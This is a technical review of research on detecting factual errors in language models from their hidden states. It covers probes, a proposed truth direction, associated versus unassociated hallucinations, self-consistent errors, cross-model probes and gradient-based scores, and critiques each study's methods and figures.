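If hidden states represented correctness the same way for every task, a probe trained on trivia should also catch mistakes in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested this on every pair of their ten datasets. For each test dataset, they chose the layer and token that worked best on it, trained a probe at that position on each of the other datasets, and measured how well each probe separated right from wrong answers in the test dataset.

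To score transfer, they subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 on the new task from 1, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which usually ranked wrong answers above right ones, counted as 0.7. This makes sense for finding out whether two tasks share any signal, even a reversed one. But it can overstate how well a probe would work as a monitor, since nobody could tell without new labels that its scores needed reversing.

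Even so, probes trained on other tasks mostly did poorly. They rarely did better than the lowest logit at the exact answer tokens, which needs no training. Most of their AUROC scores were above 0.5, which alone would suggest a shared signal, but most of the apparent transfer disappeared when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the logit's AUROC.

The exceptions were tasks that call for similar skills. Probes transferred to some extent among TriviaQA, film roles and HotpotQA, which all require recall of facts, and among tasks that require common sense, such as Winobias. The other three models showed similar broad patterns but differed notably in detail. Probes transferred better in one direction than the other between TriviaQA and Math, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain. They conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

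The subtraction does not fully support that conclusion, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different errors. A transferred probe that only matches the logit's AUROC might still carry information that the logit lacks. Testing this would require combining the two. It is clearer that, in practice, a probe trained on one kind of question may predict errors on another kind no better than the logit, which the model already outputs.

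### The dispute over a single truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) make the best-known case for a general signal. They argue that large models have a truth direction, a line through the space of hidden states with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other, whatever the topic. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short, uncontroversial statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

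Their preferred way of finding the direction is to subtract the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

A fitted probe can classify statements well even if its weights don't point in the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it, a false one adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated property adds c·(1, 1), where c varies widely between statements. The unrelated property averages out, so θ, the difference between the mean true and false states, is (2, 0), which is the direction of truth. A fitted probe will tend towards the weights (1, −1), because these cancel c and separate the statements perfectly, even though truth affects only the first entry.

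Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on English translations of Spanish words. In the two larger models, accuracy was above 95% with every method they tried. The probes were detecting more than plausible text. A negated statement can be probable but false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements.

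They also intervened in the model's computation by adding the direction θ to the hidden states at the end of a false statement, then had the model label the statement TRUE or FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as TRUE with as much confidence as it does true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction found from number comparisons scored 0.66 on translations. The reverse change, from true to false, scored 1.03. This is evidence that the model uses the direction.

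However, a direction found from probable and improbable text scored 0.68 for making the model treat false statements as true, slightly more than the truth direction, but only 0.27 for the reverse. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are closely correlated for plain translation statements.

They also document failures, citing a finding by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did not generalize to statements containing "not". In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, they found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction separating true from false negations of those statements. The two sets shared a common direction only in later layers. True and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements in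 that model, but in the same direction in the largest one.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent narrower features, such as a close association between two names. The association between "Paris" and "France", for example, correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. Training a probe on both kinds of statement should cancel the effect of such a feature, and it did improve transfer.

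Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way training could produce a truth signal. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. Azaria and Mitchell had supposed something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues report that experiments with ordinary pretrained models support the pattern.

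Orgad and colleagues' transfer results are mostly compatible with Marks and Tegmark's findings, although Orgad and colleagues present them as a challenge. Marks and Tegmark define truth as a property of statements and explicitly exclude correct answers to questions. They found the general direction mainly in models with at least 13 billion parameters, whereas Orgad and colleagues' models had 7 or 8 billion. Orgad and colleagues also trained each probe on a single dataset, which is when a probe is most likely to rely on narrow features. They suggest that more varied training data might help, as in *Truth is Universal* (2024), which argues for a general linear signal. Their results show that a probe trained on one task usually fails to isolate a general signal, but not that no such signal exists.

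Even a general truth direction would be of limited use for detecting confident errors. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models were very likely to judge correctly, and acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from features such as being commonly believed. If a model has learned a popular falsehood from its training text, the direction may well mark it as true. The direction should work better on errors where the model has learned the right answer but gives another.

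### Picking the right answer from thirty

Orgad and colleagues looked for errors of this kind by sampling 30 answers to each question and having the probe choose the one it scored highest. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe chose Blaenavon, which is correct.

The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions each method answered correctly. The first method takes the most probable token at each step, and the second takes the most frequent of the 30 answers.

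| Questions | Most probable tokens | Most frequent answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Usually right | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Many different answers, at least one right | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Usually the same wrong answer, right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |

The last row is the most striking, but it needs careful interpretation because Orgad and colleagues used the reference answers to select these questions. The most frequent answer is wrong on them by definition, so any method that sometimes chooses a different answer will gain. A random choice from the 30 answers was right 15% of the time, though the probe was right far more often, at 53%. On questions where the model was usually right, the probe did 10 percentage points worse than the most frequent answer because it sometimes rejected a correct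 majority. Someone without the reference answers cannot tell which kind of question they have, so the first row is the fairer measure. There, the probe did 4 percentage points better than the most frequent answer.

The probe's lead was larger in arithmetic, where choosing answers with the probe was correct on 70% of all problems and choosing the most frequent answer was correct on 57%. The probe gave no gain for the base version of Mistral on TriviaQA, where it chose correctly on 62% of questions, compared with 63% for the most probable tokens and 65% for the most frequent answer. This is consistent with the finding that the base model's token probabilities separated right from wrong trivia answers as well as the probe did.

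Orgad and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors. They take the results as evidence that a model can encode the correct answer and still keep producing a wrong one, perhaps because training rewards likely text more than accurate text. But the probe learned from thousands of labelled answers, so it could succeed even if the model itself does not rank the correct answer above the one it gives.

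They also trained probes to predict how a model's 30 answers to a question would be distributed, using the hidden states from a single answer. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84 for identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.67 for identifying questions on which it mostly repeated one wrong answer.

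## Wrong answers recalled from real knowledge

Probes may have trouble with repeated wrong answers because some of these answers come from things the model has learned. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that has learned this association can use it to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of", where they count "Chicago" as correct, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where "Chicago" is wrong. (Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so "taught" would make a better example.) If the model processes both prompts in much the same way, its hidden states may not reveal which answer is false.

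An associated hallucination is a wrong answer that draws on what the model has learned about the subject. An unassociated hallucination doesn't draw on any such knowledge. For example, a model might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" although it has learned nothing about her.

### How a model recalls a fact

Cheang and colleagues start from three steps of factual recall that Geva and colleagues described in 2023. When a prompt asks for Obama's birthplace, the early layers add information the model has learned about him to the hidden states of his name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. Attention is the part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens into a token's hidden state, weighting some tokens more than others. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute and raise the probability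 of "Honolulu".

In both Obama prompts, the name comes before "studied" or "born". Later tokens cannot affect the name's hidden states, so those states are identical in the two prompts. They may show that the model has learned a lot about Obama, but they cannot show which of the two prompts it will get wrong. Any difference has to appear at later tokens, where the model combines the name with the rest of the prompt.

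If the model has learned little about a name, attention has little information about it to transfer, so the rest of the prompt largely determines the answer. For example, the model completes "was born in the city of" with a city because a city fits the wording.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

To study the two kinds of error separately, Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each was an incomplete sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The Obama prompts are only an illustration. They gave the prompts from Wikidata to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and always took the most probable next token.

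They then ran each prompt again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens, which kept information about the person from reaching the end of the prompt. To measure how much this changed the model's output probabilities, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution over next tokens, Q is the distribution after blocking and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

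JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

summed over all tokens. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If blocking changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. If it changes them from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is only 0.007.

The cut-off was the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the cut-off, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. The counts for Mistral were similar.

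Associated hallucinations mostly concerned well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in the questions into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often they appear in training text. For the least viewed group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most viewed group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors about obscure people but 29% of the errors about popular ones. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, this kind of error will be more common in practice than the overall 16%.

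The hidden states followed the same division. In LLaMA's middle layers, the norm of the subject tokens' hidden states was about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers. The norm was about the same for associated hallucinations and correct answers.

At the last token of the prompt, the hidden states in the early layers were nearly the same whichever person the prompt was about, because the prompts shared most of their wording. The states moved apart as later layers added information about each person. Cheang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. By layer 25, the average similarity had fallen from about 0.9 to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. The unassociated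 hallucinations formed a separate cluster, while the associated ones were mixed in with the correct answers.

### How well detectors catch each kind

The table shows how well five signals separated LLaMA's correct answers from each kind of hallucination, measured by AUROC. For each kind, Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations and tested it on 200 of each.

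| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe, subject's tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe, attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detected unassociated hallucinations well, including the subject's popularity, which requires no access to the model. On associated hallucinations, token probability and popularity did no better than guessing. Agreement between five sampled answers scored 0.62 on associated hallucinations and 0.84 on unassociated ones. For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

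A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would make a poor monitor. At a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of LLaMA's associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of its correct answers. Across all of LLaMA's answers of these two kinds, it would catch about 850 errors and wrongly flag about 1,100 correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the same cut-off caught 87% and flagged only 7.5% of correct answers.

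Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline questions they would get wrong. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not separate the last two groups. When they trained the model on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had produced such hallucinations.

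### Whether hidden states track recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned information, not whether its answer is true. But part of this result follows from how they sorted the errors. They classify a wrong answer as "associated" only if blocking the subject changes the output more than it does for the average correct answer. This selects the errors that most resemble correct recall, so detectors predictably have trouble telling the two apart.

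The rule probably also selects confident errors. Blocking the subject can greatly change the output when the model puts most of its probability on one name, but it usually has less effect when the model already spreads its probability over many common names. This selection could explain much of the fall in token probability's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.49.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting rule guarantees some of the similarity in attention, but they point to two interventions that they did not use for sorting. In one, they corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens at each layer in turn. In the other, they did the same to the last token. Both interventions strongly affected the output for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but had a much weaker effect for unassociated hallucinations.

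The first intervention is not a fully independent test. Information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention, so damaging that information should have much the same effect as blocking the attention. Corrupting the last token is a better test, although it too may have a larger effect on outputs whose probabilities were concentrated before the intervention.

Even if correct answers and associated hallucinations arise through the same steps, their hidden states could differ in a way that reveals the error. The model might represent how well a recalled name fits the question. The overlap between the two groups does not rule this out, because a probe can separate heavily overlapping groups if they differ consistently in one direction. The probe's AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is above the chance level of 0.5, which shows that some difference exists.

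This difference may have nothing to do with truth. All associated hallucinations lie above the cut-off, but many correct answers must lie below it, because the cut-off is their average. A probe could therefore treat unusually strong dependence on the subject as a sign of error. It might also have learned that the model gets some of the four relations wrong more often than others.

A better probe might still score higher. The last-token probe used only the final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues usually got their best results from middle and later layers, at the answer tokens. Some associated hallucinations may also be wrong answers to questions the model can answer correctly, and these could be easier to detect from its internal state.

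In these experiments, the hidden states differ most visibly by whether the model draws on learned information about the subject. Any further signal of truth is much weaker, at least where Cheang and colleagues looked for it, so the results support a narrower conclusion than "recall, not truth".

### Features that mark a name as familiar

The good results on unassociated hallucinations have a plausible mechanism. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found parts of the hidden state that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

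x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is a number that measures how active that direction is, and b is a constant. For any hidden state, nearly all the a values are 0. A feature is a direction together with its activity, and it often corresponds to something a person can name.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out names in between. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. They then looked for features that separated known from unknown names well in all four categories.

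The features that best distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones were in the middle layers. One activated on names such as LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another activated on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It also activated more often on songs released after the models' training data ended.

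Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the models use these features by adding the features' directions to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could even make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to this feature's direction, the model declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but with this feature strengthened, it invented an answer.

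The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added directions were about twice as long as the hidden states, which may be a much larger change than these features ever cause in normal use. But removing the unknown-name direction avoids this problem, and it also changed how often the model declined to answer.

The same features affect the attention step of recall. Attention consists of many units called heads, some of which extract facts about a name and move them to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced the heads' attention to names, even known ones, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

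This fits the pattern Cheang and colleagues found. If an unfamiliar name reduces attention to the subject, little information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, and blocking that information changes little. A wrong answer would then count as unassociated. The two papers used different models and names, so the link is an inference.

A model can recognise a famous singer's name without having learned the particular fact a question asks for, such as who her mother is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how this can lead to errors in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines to answer by default, but features for recognised names suppress the refusal. If they do so when the model hasn't learned the requested fact, it answers anyway. A monitor that reads only the known-name feature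 would then classify the invented answer as safe.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors directly. They used the hidden state just before the chat model starts its answer, and excluded questions it declined to answer. The best feature in Gemma 2B separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activated on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Because the test combined errors about familiar and unfamiliar names, it does not show whether this feature would detect associated hallucinations.

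The model's stated confidence was a less reliable guide to its knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly increased this tendency.

### A separate group of confident errors in a small model

In LLaMA, associated hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers, but Kazei reports a group of confident errors that is separate from the correct answers. The study tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, 296 about facts from before the model's training cutoff and 488 about later ones. The model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong.

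For each question, Kazei recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, then reduced each state to a point in a plane using principal component analysis, which finds, without using labels, the directions in which the states vary most. In a middle layer, correct answers, wrong answers and refusals overlapped heavily. In the last layer, the refusals formed a distinct cluster, and a tight group of confident wrong answers separated from everything else.

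The group might reflect the kind of question rather than whether the answer was wrong. This could easily be true of recent questions, because nearly all of them named a year. Simple features of the wording identified questions from after the cutoff with 95% accuracy. All 147 refusals were responses to post-cutoff questions, so the date probably helps explain the refusal cluster.

The date explains the confident errors less well. Kazei doesn't break down the whole group by date, but four of the model's five most confident errors concerned facts from before the cutoff. For example, the model named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, and Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft as US president from 1909 to 1913. Adenauer and Roosevelt had held those offices at other times, so these look like associated hallucinations, although Kazei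 did not test for that. The fifth error, about a recent fact, was the claim that Ridley Scott had not directed a sequel to *Gladiator*.

Topic and wording are more likely explanations. Many questions came from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", with up to 100 questions per source file. Questions that differ only in the year should produce similar hidden states, and a model that gets one wrong will probably get many of the others wrong, which alone could produce a tight cluster of errors.

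A search through 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder gives this explanation some support. The feature that best distinguished wrong answers from correct ones responded to words about winning awards. It was active on 22% of wrong answers, 1% of correct ones and none of the refusals. Kazei does not connect this feature with the separate group, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The search found no feature that marked wrong answers in general, but it could have missed one because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

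It is also uncertain how confident these errors were. Kazei averaged the log-probabilities of all tokens in a reply, and Qwen's replies often repeated much of the question. Suppose a reply has 18 easily predicted tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and a two-token name with a probability of 0.6 for each token. The average then corresponds to 0.94 per token, close to the 0.95 or so of the five most confident errors, even though the name's tokens had much lower probabilities.

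Probes on the same hidden states gave little evidence of a general difference between right and wrong answers. The best probe predicted whether an answer was correct with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a classifier that used only the question's wording, subject area and expected difficulty. On obscure questions from before the cutoff, the probe's accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 83.0% for such a classifier.

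Refusals were easier to distinguish from wrong answers. A probe separated the two with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best classifier that used only the question. The probe's advantage was slightly larger when Kazei included only questions from after the cutoff, so the date alone cannot explain it.

This signal seems to concern how a reply will begin. When Kazei pushed hidden states towards refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, nearly all the replies opened with a typical refusal word such as "As", from "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. When Kazei instead left the hidden states unchanged and forced replies to start with "As", 37% were refusals. Kazei suggests that Qwen, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, attempts an answer by default, and that a wrong answer is an attempt made without the necessary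 fact.

On PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, improved the prediction of correct answers by about 25 percentage points over the best classifier that used only the question. The improvement was still about 21 points when Kazei left out refusals. For Qwen3-1.7B it was only about 4 points. Kazei suggests that Llama's training to decline questions it would get wrong may have strengthened the signal.

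Cheang and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that Llama's advantage on PopQA comes largely from recognising unfamiliar names. In their data, the subject's popularity alone was a good detector of unassociated hallucinations. The hidden state can carry information about how familiar a name is to the model, while a classifier given only the question's wording has little of this information. If this explanation is right, the advantage would shrink on errors about familiar names.

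## Wrong answers the model repeats every time

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how strongly they depended on the subject of the question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether the model repeats them when asked the same question again. Wrong answers recalled through a strong association may often be self-consistent errors, which the model repeats every time, but neither paper measured the overlap.

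Tan and colleagues first generate the model's greedy answer by taking the most probable token at each step. If this answer is wrong, they sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classify the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers entail one another, and as inconsistent if any answer differs in meaning.

The temperature changes the probabilities from which the program samples. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a one-word wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the correct answer 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is about 40%. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. Some self-consistent errors may therefore be cases where the model gave the correct answer a fair probability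 but it never appeared in the samples.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer on all ten draws for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which can only help if the model is uncertain about the answers it repeats.

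### Why agreement between samples fails

Self-consistent errors have a semantic entropy of 0, so they can never look more suspicious than a correct answer. At best they tie with the correct answers that the model also repeats every time. If q is the share of correct answers with an entropy of 0, then

AUROC = q/2,

since a tie counts as half. This cannot exceed 0.5, however many samples the method uses. At q = 0.92 it is 0.46, which is the score Tan and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

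Across four models and two datasets, their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A score above 0.5 is possible only if some of these errors had nonzero entropy, perhaps because the model varied its answer when it was sampled again.

### What a probe can still detect

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built one set of self-consistent errors and another with the same number of inconsistent errors, then added the same number of correct answers to each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

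| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability, averaged over the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The probe was a small neural network that took the last token's hidden state as input. When it was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, its AUROC across the four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and from 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors. So hidden states carry some information about errors that repeated sampling cannot detect, though less than about other errors.

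These scores are higher than the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues reported for associated hallucinations. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues probed the hidden state after the answer, while Cheang and colleagues probed it before the answer began.

Part of the probe's success could also come from how the sets were built. All the errors in the first set were perfectly consistent, but Tan and colleagues do not describe requiring this of the correct answers. A trained probe might have learned to treat high consistency as a sign of error, a rule that would fail on ordinary answers. This can explain little of the probe's success for Llama on SciQ, because reversing the semantic entropy score would give an AUROC of only 0.54. For Mistral on SciQ, the same reversal would give 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the probe.

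### Errors that persist in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. On SciQ and TriviaQA, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these errors made up a growing share of the total.

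The larger models did not necessarily keep making the same mistakes. If larger models concentrate more probability on one answer, some errors that used to vary may become self-consistent, while the models correct some of the old self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest misconceptions common in the training text or biases from later training.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) also warns against treating consistency as a sign of reliability. It measures consistency differently, by whether a model applies a concept the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, higher consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

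### Adding a second model's hidden states

A wrong answer that one model always repeats is often not the answer another model would give. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues use this in a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, record the second model's hidden state, and train a separate probe on it. The combined error score is

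score = (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂,

where s₁ comes from the first model's probe, s₂ from the second model's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they choose on validation data. For example, if the first probe gives an answer an error score of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.9, the combined score at λ = 0.5 is 0.55. The second model only has to read the text once and does not generate an answer of its own.

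Adding Qwen2.5-14B as a second model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. The AUROC rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.08. This is probably because a second model that has learned the right answer can process the wrong answer as a mismatch, even if the first model has no information that contradicts it.

The method depends on the two models making different mistakes, so a second model that has learned the same falsehood will probably not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.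 When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair.

### Whether this still reads the first model's state

Tan and colleagues tried four different second models on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Chosen λ | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
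|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was λ = 1, which leaves out the first model's hidden state. With Llama-3.1-70B, the first model's state added only 0.005 to the AUROC. The second model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so its probe would give the same score if a person had written the same answer. In these two cases the method works much like asking a better-informed reader, so its success is not evidence that the first model's state distinguishes the error.

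The first model's state was more useful when combined with the two small models, which alone did slightly worse than that state. Even there, the improvement might come from combining two imperfect estimates of how hard a question is.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's state contains information about its own errors that another model's state lacks. For each of three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained probes to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question.

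On the full test sets, a model's own state had no reliable advantage over another model's state. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on the other model's state can do well by predicting that model's own success. Ashuach and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not.

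On these questions, a model's own state was better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was small. In a version of the test that added Qwen-3-32B, the three original models showed gains of between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The reported percentages imply that the largest of these gains raised the AUROC from about 0.50 to 0.53. The advantage grew in later layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact.

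Those probes read only the question, so they could not use a mismatch between the question and the answer. Studies of longer answers, where the probes read the generated text, had similar results. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes on one model detected invented names and details in other models' text nearly as well as in that model's own text, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports that a second model, even a smaller one, can match or beat the model that wrote a text at locating where a false passage begins.

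### How the gradient reacts to noise

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for a signal that needs neither a second model nor labelled answers. They suppose that a fact learned from many different passages depends on many of the model's weights, so small changes to the weights hardly affect it. They expect an error memorised from a few noisy examples to depend on more exact weight values.

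The difference would show up in the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½cw², where w is a weight's distance from its best value and c is the curvature. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, is cw. If the weight is 0.1 from its best value, the gradient is 0.1 at a curvature of 1, but 1 at a curvature of 10. Computing the curvature of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Liew and colleagues disturb the input instead and measure how the gradient changes.

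First, a separate program finds the main name in the model's answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to that name. Liew and colleagues compute the gradient g of this loss for all the weights in the last layer. They then add random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens at the input, and compute a second gradient g′. The score is

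S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and cos is the cosine similarity. If g has a length of 2 and the noise barely turns it, leaving a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.2. If the cosine drops to 0.1, the score is 1.8, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

To test the method on "stubborn" errors, they sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and kept only questions with highly consistent answers. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they applied the same filter to correct answers and errors. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Its lead over the best alternative in each test ranged from 0.005 to 0.12. Semantic entropy always scored above chance (0.5), so the filter must have left some variation between samples.

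They also measured the curvature itself for 50 correct answers and 50 stubborn errors from Llama-3-8B, all with a probability above 80%. The curvature was 2.5 times larger on average for the errors, and its correlation with the gradient score was 0.86.

One problem with the curvature explanation is that the score depends partly on ordinary confidence. The gradient with respect to the answer token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so its magnitude is 0.2 at p = 0.8 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. A less confident answer therefore tends to have a longer g and a higher score. Liew and colleagues compared their method with an entropy measure averaged over the reply's length, but not with the probability of the name alone. That comparison matters because Orgad and colleagues had found that probability can be a much better signal when it is measured only on the answer's own tokens.

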